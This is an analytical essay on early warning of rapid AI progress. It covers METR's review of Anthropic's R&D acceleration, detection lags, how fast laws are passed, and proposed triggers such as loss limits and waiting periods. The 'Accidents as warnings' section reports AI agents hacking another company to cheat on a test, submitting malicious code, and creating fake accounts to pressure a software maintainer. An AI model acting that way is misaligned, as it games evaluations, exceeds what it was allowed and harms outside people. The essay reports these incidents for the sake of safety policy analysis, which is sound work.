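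In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and the next day Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have already been crossed. She had not taken part in METR's investigation or seen the unredacted report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of an earlier date, 15 July, was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

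The estimates are so close to two that whether the threshold has been passed depends partly on how one reads the policy. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to overall capabilities, which may be improving more slowly where work requires judgement. The ratio would also be lower if it were measured against a faster sustained period in Anthropic's past. METR's central estimate is 1.9 if the whole speed-up counts, but about 1.7 if only AI's contribution counts, because METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

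Cotra's reading still seems more natural. The policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the speed-up, and METR thinks it is the main one. Anthropic also needs only to expect a doubling, not to have observed one. It has written that it may imminently meet the threshold, which is already close to expecting a doubling. But METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3, so nobody can show that AI had crossed the threshold in July.

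If it had, the public learned of this possibility at least 113 days later. METR started work 28 days after 15 July, investigated for 78 days and published a week after that. At twice the historical pace, AI made as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in 226. The delay is close to the four months the government in the running example needs.

The lag was much shorter for Anthropic, which had written down its doubts by 14 August. A regulator with the right to read the private report could have learned of them 83 days before the public did. Since METR judged the risk from these models to be low, the delay probably did little harm. It would have done much more harm if the next threshold had been only a few months away.

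### What outsiders could not see

The public still knows little about why METR reached its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence it found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

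Mowshowitz says Anthropic let METR see information including data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. The redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for thinking AI is the main cause of the speed-up. The redacted material would help show whether the acceleration will continue, and so how long the next gap will be.

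METR's agreement with Anthropic included verifying how the company divided its computing power between uses, but Anthropic dropped this check from the scope partway through, according to a Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026). The check might have helped test Tadepalli's suggestion that extra chips for experiments explain part of the acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is desirable.

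Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is reasonable, because faster progress at rival companies would shorten the gaps between milestones and reduce the time that earlier detection is meant to save. But it applies much more to research methods than to the size of the speed-up. METR was able to publish the figure of 1.97, which suggests Anthropic could have given a more informative estimate in August without helping its rivals.

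Full disclosure would not have settled everything, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Some outside assessments involve less redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act without permission. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. How fast a company's research is accelerating is probably more commercially sensitive than this risk.

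Mowshowitz thinks the public evidence should have been enough. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been warning that progress was accelerating. Yet the finding surprised many informed people, including METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Companies that sell AI benefit from making it sound impressive, so outsiders have some reason to discount their warnings. An independent evaluator can make such claims more credible, but in this case that took another 85 days. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

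### How many milestones pass unseen

A delay of a few months does little harm when milestones are years apart. If the gap between them stays constant, dividing the delay by the gap and rounding down gives the number of further milestones AI passes before anyone hears of the first. The table compares three of the delays described above.

| Gap between milestones | With a lag of 14 days | With a lag of 29 days | With a lag of 113 days |
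|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 days | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 days | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 days | 2 | 5 | 22 |

If the gaps keep shrinking, AI passes more milestones during the same lag each time. The next table assumes a constant lag of 113 days and returns to the scenario in which AI has just automated AI research, the next doubling of software efficiency takes one month, and milestones are three doublings apart. It shows how many later milestones AI has already passed when the public hears of each one. "All" means that the formula reaches infinity before the news comes out. In reality AI would hit some ceiling first, but the public would still hear nothing until AI had passed every milestone below that ceiling or the 113 days were up.

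| Returns exponent r | When news of full automation arrives | When news of the next milestone arrives | When news of the one after that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 3 | all |
| 1.67 | all | all | all |

At r = 1.2, the first report would be one milestone out of date and the next would be three, even though the evaluators would be working as fast as before.

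Faster reporting helps only for a while. If the lag were 29 days instead of 113, the public would hear of full automation, and of each of the next two milestones, before AI passed the following one. About five and a half months after automation, the gaps between milestones would become shorter than 29 days, and each report would again arrive after AI had passed the next milestone. For the government in the running example, the same improvement would cut the total delay only from 22 months to 19.

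## How quickly governments and companies respond to early signs

The government in the running example needs 22 months, 18 of which it spends responding. Those 18 months begin only when someone decides to act on the news, and an accurate test result may not be enough to prompt that decision. People have to notice that AI has passed a milestone and see it as a sign of something larger, and the news has to reach someone with the power to respond. Many people watched a program beat the world's best Go players, but most of them took it as news about Go. A company may understand exactly what its own unreleased model means but have no power over its rivals.

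### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no event will ever persuade people in general that advanced AI is close. He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. He argues that a fire alarm removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too, even though he considers it weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door and cannot recall an alarm that turned out to be real.

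Yudkowsky thinks AI will only ever give ambiguous warning signs. Whenever it masters a task, sceptics can reply that the task was easier than it looked, and they will often be right. Nobody knows beforehand how much intelligence a task takes, so the first impressive tasks that AI masters tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about AI. Yudkowsky took the Go program AlphaGo more seriously because it used more general methods, but he admits that nobody could know whether it meant human-level AI within ten years.

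Experts may not see a breakthrough coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. People further from the work would have been surprised even later. Researchers' sense of difficulty is little help, because companies pay them to do whatever is hard with current tools, so the job feels hard however close the goal is. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, one group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation within 121 years, while another gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task within 44. A reader of the essay suggests that the answers differed because the first group had just dated several occupations in order of difficulty and wanted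 to be consistent. According to a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), people who wait for certainty will on average "not act at all until after it’s essentially over".

Another reader compares the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up, so a rational forecaster gives no warning. If advanced AI depends on a few unpredictable insights, the expected wait for it would also stay the same until it arrived. But recent forecasts have changed. Kokotajlo's dates, for example, moved several years closer in less than a year, largely because of new measurements.

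The fear of looking foolish also seems weaker than Yudkowsky expected. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm that takes over the entire internet. Elon Musk, who runs a competing company, replied, "Dario is right." But Yudkowsky allowed that such talk might become acceptable very shortly before the end, so his prediction has clearly failed only if advanced AI turns out to be further away.

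He was right that people would still dispute the signs. Five days after METR reported that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, because expert reviewers had unambiguously rejected the best agents' papers. Both findings can be true, and an official who wants to wait can cite the second.

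### Accidents as warnings

People who expect the world to react in time often expect accidents, rather than AI achievements, to prompt the reaction. A "warning shot" is an accident that shows people a danger while they can still prevent something worse. It shows that AI can do harm but, unlike a fire alarm, gives little evidence of how close transformative AI is. It is harder to dismiss as hype, though, and someone usually has to explain what went wrong. Like the precursor milestones, or "canaries", that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested watching, a warning shot helps only if it comes early enough. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection about timing to his plan.

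OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several accidents in July 2026. OpenAI said that one of its systems had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained access to real computer systems because an outside company had set up a test environment incorrectly.

On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts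 to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that nobody was harmed, but considered the incident serious because companies increasingly let models work for long periods without supervision.

The institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and published a report a week later. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how staff design them. Most testing resumed about nine weeks after the incident. Anthropic took about a month to change some of its practices.

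This is decent evidence for the warning-shot view, particularly because the accidents revealed little that was new. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in its published documents about the models, but the accidents added urgency.

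But AISI and Anthropic were changing things they controlled. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models or change how they build them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now appear during development. It also says that AISI does not seek to impose requirements.

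In early August, weeks after the first accidents, the White House completed a framework for testing whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The framework was not a response to the accidents, because it came from an executive order signed on 2 June, before any of them became public (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Companies can decline the tests.

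In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) attributes a wave of public alarm in September to the Hugging Face hack and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, and says such waves have occurred about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development. If each wave fades within months, a government that needs 18 months to pass a law will finish after most voters have stopped asking for it. Sinha also thinks that talk of superintelligence misdirects public concern. If so, more alarm would not necessarily produce better laws.

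A worse accident might provoke a stronger response. But it would probably require more capable AI, so it would come later and leave less time before transformative AI.

### Why effects come later than capabilities

Most people will notice AI through its effects on their work, their hospital or their bank, which take time to appear. Kapoor and colleagues argue that how fast AI transforms society will be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by the speed of AI progress. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They think such delays could be shortened, and want researchers to ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes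 are dangerous.

Delays between capability milestones and their economic effects spread those effects out only if some delays are longer than others, or if people adopt each capability gradually. If every capability took three years to reach the economy, milestones a month apart would have effects a month apart, three years later. The delays in the example below are invented.

| AI becomes able to | Month AI passes the milestone | Delay before wide use | Month of the main effect |
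|---|---|---|---|
| Write nearly all business software | 0 | 1 year | 12 |
| Design effective drugs | 3 | 8 years | 99 |
| Run a factory | 4 | 4 years | 52 |

AI passes all three milestones within four months, but their effects are more than three years apart and come in a different order. Workers, hospitals and regulators of ordinary products would therefore have much longer than four months to adapt. Economic effects would be a poor early warning, because the first appears eight months after AI passes the last milestone.

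Some dangers also arise without the delay. The July accidents happened during tests and did not depend on business adoption. Automating AI research requires only one adopter, the company that built the AI, and no clinical trial. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger for the economy as a whole than for work inside a laboratory. They seem to accept this, since they take the automation of AI research seriously and plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research regularly to get early warning of it.

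When organisations respond slowly, they delay protective measures as well as disruption. In the Forethought paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to technology advancing at its normal pace while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

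### How long laws and agreements take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. The first bans applied 45 months later, in February 2025. Duties for companies that make general-purpose models applied after 51 months, and the Commission could fine those companies only after 63 months. The rules for many high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

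Counting from the proposal may be unfair, because the law is very broad and few people considered it urgent in 2021. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a better starting point, because it was hard to overlook and a bill was already moving through the European institutions. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added some. Those rules applied 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and fines became possible after 44 months.

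The running example's 18 months therefore look optimistic. A government that took four months to learn of the milestone and another 32 to respond would use up the entire three-year gap in Davidson's median forecast. If the gap were 14 months, the government's response would be 22 months late.

Legislatures can act much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week. By then people were dying and hardly anyone disputed the cause. Yudkowsky expects no such agreement about AI. Some steps stay slow even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. Forethought notes that this may have been because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

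Responses to AI in late 2026 were quick but weak. When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, he promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, including desks and company laptops. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon committed to the same idea. Both promises are voluntary. Amodei's other proposals would require governments to coordinate with authoritarian states and to exempt companies from competition law so that the companies could agree on safety standards.

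He hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two. Even one year could be enough for a government to respond in time. If two milestones are 14 months apart, a government that needs 22 months to respond is eight months late. With an extra year between them, it would be four months early.

Diplomacy moved at a similar speed. Also in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate"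 and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot compel them to do so, and even if they meet his deadline, the framework will arrive in late 2027, the year in which the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to take over AI research. Countries that wanted it to have legal force would then have to write it into their own laws.

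| Response | Start | Finish | Time taken | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first changes after its July incidents | 30 July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 1 month | Only Anthropic |
| AISI's safer testing | 28 July 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 9 weeks | Only AISI |
| US tests of AI hacking abilities | 2 June 2026 | Early August 2026 | 2 months | Nobody |
| UN framework | 23 November 2026 | Target: November 2027 | 12 months, if on time | Undecided |
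| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months | Companies that offer such models in the EU |

The quick responses took less time than most of the forecast gaps between milestones, but the only response with legal force over AI companies took longer than nearly all of the median gaps. The weaker measures would not stop a company that wanted to continue, but they could still save time later. A working channel between Washington and Beijing might reduce the time it takes to detect an accident in either country, and officials who already know each other can negotiate faster.

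### What has to start before the warning

If binding measures take years, work on them has to start before the milestone. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which preparations are worth making that early. They begin with the objection that only work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) is worthwhile. According to this objection, a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make other preparations useless, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than people can.

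They accept that work on some problems can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much better. They also expect nanotechnology and technology that alters people's preferences to arrive late, so most preparation for these can wait, although a few people should learn about them now.

Other problems will arrive before AI can help with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. If it succeeded, it would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. Opportunities can also disappear early. Countries are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one had barely changed in nearly 60 years.

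The argument about time lags bears most directly on early warning. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Political leaders serve for years at a time, so voters and parties will have chosen whoever is in office during an intelligence explosion well before it begins. Officials also need time to learn the subject. Work on negotiating treaties, choosing leaders and educating officials has to start early whether or not superintelligence turns out to be aligned.

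Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first, because the winner would no longer have a reason to agree. For example, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it got there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything.

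This argument is more fragile than the one about time lags. Each side has to believe that the other would keep its promise after winning, and a country has less reason to make the deal as it grows more confident of its lead. The chance to make a deal could disappear well before superintelligence exists. Sinha quotes Trump telling the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", which suggests that he might not settle for a share.

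In reply to doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of the preparation would have few downsides if it doesn't. They compare preparing to buying home insurance, which people cannot do once they see smoke. The argument is convincing for training officials or letting civil servants use the best AI models, which those in sensitive jobs could not easily do in 2025. It is less convincing for slowing AI development, which would delay medical and economic benefits whether or not the danger was real. A government would want stronger evidence before doing that, and if progress is gradual, there may never be an obvious moment to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

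## Warning rules fixed in advance

A warning rule fixed in advance specifies a measurement, who takes it, the value that triggers the rule, and the action that follows, so the drafting and bargaining happen before the signal. Agreeing beforehand only on what counts as the start of an intelligence explosion saves little time, because officials learn sooner that they must act but still spend the same 18 months working out how.

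Suppose the government in the running example had passed such a law and needed only one month to activate it. With the same four-month detection lag, it would need 5 months in total instead of 22. If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and milestones are three doublings apart, the fourth gap at r = 1.2 lasts nine months, so this government could respond before the next milestone in all four gaps. At r = 2, it could do so in the first gap, which lasts 21 months, but not in the second, which lasts 2.6.

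### Safety margins

A company could promise to stop, or to have much stronger protections in place, once its best model comes within four doublings of a capability it considers dangerous. Four doublings is a factor of 16, which sounds generous. But the purpose of the margin is to buy time, and the growth law determines how much it buys. If the doubling that begins at the trigger takes D, then for any r above 1

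time bought by n doublings = D(1 − q^n) / (1 − q), where q = 2^−(r−1)

Under exponential growth the answer is simply nD. The table assumes that D is six months, and gives the time bought in months.

| Returns exponent r | Margin of 4 doublings | Margin of 8 doublings | Margin of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 48 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 19.7 | 31.1 | 46.4 |
| 1.5 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 11.3 | just under 12 | 12 |

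At r = 2, going from four doublings to eight multiplies the margin by 16 but adds only three weeks of warning. No margin gives more than 12 months, because the formula reaches infinity by then. If capability already doubles every six months when a company writes its rule, choosing a more distant danger won't extend this limit, because the rule can't take effect before the company writes it.

A government that needs 22 months of warning would want a margin of 3.7 doublings under exponential growth and 4.6 at r = 1.2. At r = 1.5 or above, no margin is large enough. Someone who tests a proposed margin only against exponential growth will therefore approve margins that are too small for superexponential growth, when they matter most.

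### Triggers based on the doubling time

Under a hyperbola, the time left before the divergence is D / (1 − q), which is proportional to the doubling time D at any level of capability. A planner who wants to act W months before the divergence can therefore act when the doubling time falls to W(1 − q). For W = 22, that doubling time is 11 months at r = 2, 6.4 months at r = 1.5 and 2.8 months at r = 1.2. The planner doesn't have to decide which capability is dangerous. But every real danger comes before the divergence, so these are the latest triggers that could give 22 months of warning.

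In practice, people can time only doublings that have finished, and D is the length of the one now under way. The last finished doubling took D/q. At r = 2, D/q equals all the time left, so a planner who wants 22 months of warning has to act at the end of a doubling that took 22 months, when progress still looks slow.

The rule also needs the right exponent. A planner who assumes r = 1.2 and waits for a doubling time of 2.8 months will have less than six months left before the divergence if r is really 2. If the planner instead assumes r = 2 and acts when the doubling time is 11 months, but r is really 1.2, the divergence will still be seven years away. Eth and Davidson's ranges allow exponents from 0 to 1.75, which is too wide to determine which exponent to use.

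If the curve isn't a hyperbola, even a well-chosen exponent may not help. In the earlier example where model generations shortened until they took three months each, the doubling time never falls to 2.8 months, so a trigger set there would never fire, even though milestones would arrive every nine months. On Ord's curve dA/dt = e^A, a single doubling takes up almost all the remaining time. A trigger set at a doubling time of 11 months, meant to leave 22 months, would leave little more than 11.

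Rates are also harder to measure than levels. Suppose two models released a year apart differ fourfold in measured capability, which implies a doubling time of six months. If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true difference is between twofold and eightfold, and the doubling time is between 4 and 12 months. The same error in a single measurement would shift the date of a level-based trigger by only about three months.

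Companies have adopted or discussed rate triggers anyway. Tom Davidson proposed in 2025 that company safety policies limit how much AI may accelerate software progress before sufficient safeguards are in place. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks AI has already crossed, is a rate trigger set at twice the fastest earlier pace. If capability used to double every 12 months, the trigger fires when it doubles every six. The last column of the table gives the time left at that point, which is ample for a 22-month response at r = 1.2 but ten months too short at r = 2.

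In both cases the company takes the measurement, so it could avoid the trigger by attributing the extra speed to chips instead of AI, or by comparing current progress with an unusually fast period in the past. A rule that counts only speed-ups caused by AI can also delay a needed warning, because milestones come closer together whatever the cause.

### OpenAI's common limits

Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses partly to support a limit the whole industry could share. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage, which proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross the first one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. That would require concrete progress, such as a successor to the monitors that now look for misbehaviour in a model's written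 reasoning. Pachocki hopes further limits will follow.

Loss suits this purpose in some ways. Lorica notes that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A company can also track loss during training instead of waiting for a finished model and weeks of tests, so the detection lag inside the company could be close to zero.

Pachocki gave no number for the limit, but he expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, so a limit meant to come before them would be at 0.70 or higher. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). At the rate Cotra and Denain estimate for the period since February, loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with 2.7 years at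 the earlier rate. If OpenAI's best model was at 0.76 when Pachocki wrote, a limit of 0.70 would take effect around April 2027. A fixed margin in loss therefore gives much less warning now than it would have in 2025, as does a margin measured in doublings.

Each company would measure loss on its own private code, and OpenAI's essay names no outside verifier. The losses would also not be directly comparable, because models divide text into short pieces in different ways and loss is usually averaged per piece. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage, but one divides it into 1,300 pieces and the other into 1,700. Their average losses are 0.77 and 0.59, so only the second breaks a limit of 0.70 by falling below it. Davidmanheim expects this to count against Anthropic, whose models use more pieces per word. Dividing total loss by the length of the text would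 fix this. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment is easy and that they had not yet made a specific proposal.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily build a shared test set, and they worry more about cheating. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into tokens or trained its models to predict several tokens at once, because either change could have an honest purpose. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to try to bring out hidden abilities with further training. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

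### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index (149 to 137). Companies could also make their losses look worse with almost no reduction in capability. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

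The third drawback is the most serious, because a rule that pushes companies towards a more dangerous method could do harm even if everyone obeyed it. The first can be estimated. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3-point annual rise in the best scores. If leading companies are similar, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they are, particularly if a limit led them to concentrate on improvements that don't lower loss.

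Larsen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could then improve AI despite the limit. If so, the limit would take effect too late to protect the milestone before it.

Governments have a similar problem with rules based on the size of a training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such rules weaken as companies find other ways to improve their models. According to Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a rule that began at that size would not have covered them.

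Kaplan would therefore also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, his post also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies. These additions would cover much of what loss leaves out, but they would also bring back the slow tests and disputed estimates that make loss attractive. Anthropic and outsiders already interpret a similar measure of research acceleration differently.

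### Waiting periods

Kaplan suggests combining these measures with a waiting period, which Dario Amodei had proposed a few days earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes, as one of its principles for American legislation, that a company should not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period that starts when it finishes training each model that advances the frontier.

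This rule applies to every frontier model, so it doesn't require a forecast or a threshold for danger. If it covered every improved model, it would set a minimum generation time, and Ord's theorem shows that such a minimum rules out a singularity. The capability jumps between models could still grow until a single model passed several milestones at once.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the delay with the AI Futures Model. If a 60- to 90-day period began in January 2027 and covered even small improvements, the SAR would arrive about two months later, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) 3.5 to 5 months later. The 14-day version would delay the SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Anthropic is also postponing a pretraining run by six weeks. In the model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because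 research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow, and Lifland sees value in practising the technique of separating a company's newest model from its research. A company that has already done this can extend the separation quickly.

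A company could weaken the rule by releasing many small updates, none "significantly" more capable than the last, or by classifying research as ordinary engineering. Outsiders would need to see how staff use unreleased models. Amodei's proposed law would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Since Anthropic could redact most of METR's key evidence, the law would also have to specify who may see and act on what the evaluators find.

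### Numbers that only companies have

Ord's theory suggests also watching generation times, and he has proposed that AI companies report them. Release dates cannot replace these reports, because several public models can share one pretrained model and some models are never released. Shorter generations would be a direct sign that the loop is speeding up, and if they stopped getting shorter, that would suggest superexponential growth was ending.

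In the earlier example where each generation took 10% less time than the last, the government was slightly too late for the second shrinking gap, which lasted 21.3 months. If company reports had eliminated the government's four-month detection lag, it would have had more than three months to spare. Reports of generation times would not show an acceleration that came from larger gains per generation, so companies would also have to report the size of each gain. A company that improves one model continuously through reinforcement learning could plausibly claim that it had not started a new generation.

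Indicators of research automation could give an earlier signal, because AI can take over much of the research work before progress visibly accelerates. In March 2026 the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and co-authors proposed tracking, among other things, how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of staff. The computing share could mislead in the way Tadepalli warned about, since it could rise just because a company bought more chips for experiments. Either indicator would trigger action only if a government set a threshold for it and a consequence for crossing that threshold.

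Anthropic has published several indicators. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another test used 129 moments in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models were given only the work before that point and proposed a next step, and a separate Claude judged whether that step was better than the researcher's. The best model's step was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

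The second measure is closer to research taste, which in the AI Futures Model determines how quickly a fully automated company would progress. But Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, so 50% does not mean that AI matches human judgement. Anthropic also chose the sessions and supplied the judge. If a burdensome rule depended on the result, an outside organisation would have to choose the sessions and supply the judge instead.

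The value chosen for such a trigger matters less when the indicator rises quickly. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 50% in January 2027. On an S-curve through the same two points, it would reach 50% by about October 2026. A government that chose 50%, which is close to RAND's suggested trigger, may already be too late to use it as a warning.

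### Limits on speed and limits on level

Ord's list of possible restrictions includes "speed limits on capability increase per month" and pauses at particular levels of capability. OpenAI proposes a limit on level, while Amodei proposes a limit on speed. A level limit can give people as much time as they need, provided they keep to it. It requires them to know roughly the level at which danger begins and to decide what would justify going further.

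If a speed limit let capability double at most once every 7.3 months, milestones three doublings apart would arrive at least 22 months apart, whatever the exponent would otherwise have been. Milestones only half a doubling apart could still arrive within four months of each other. Companies also cannot control exactly how much capability a training run will add, so one model could add more than the limit allows in a year.

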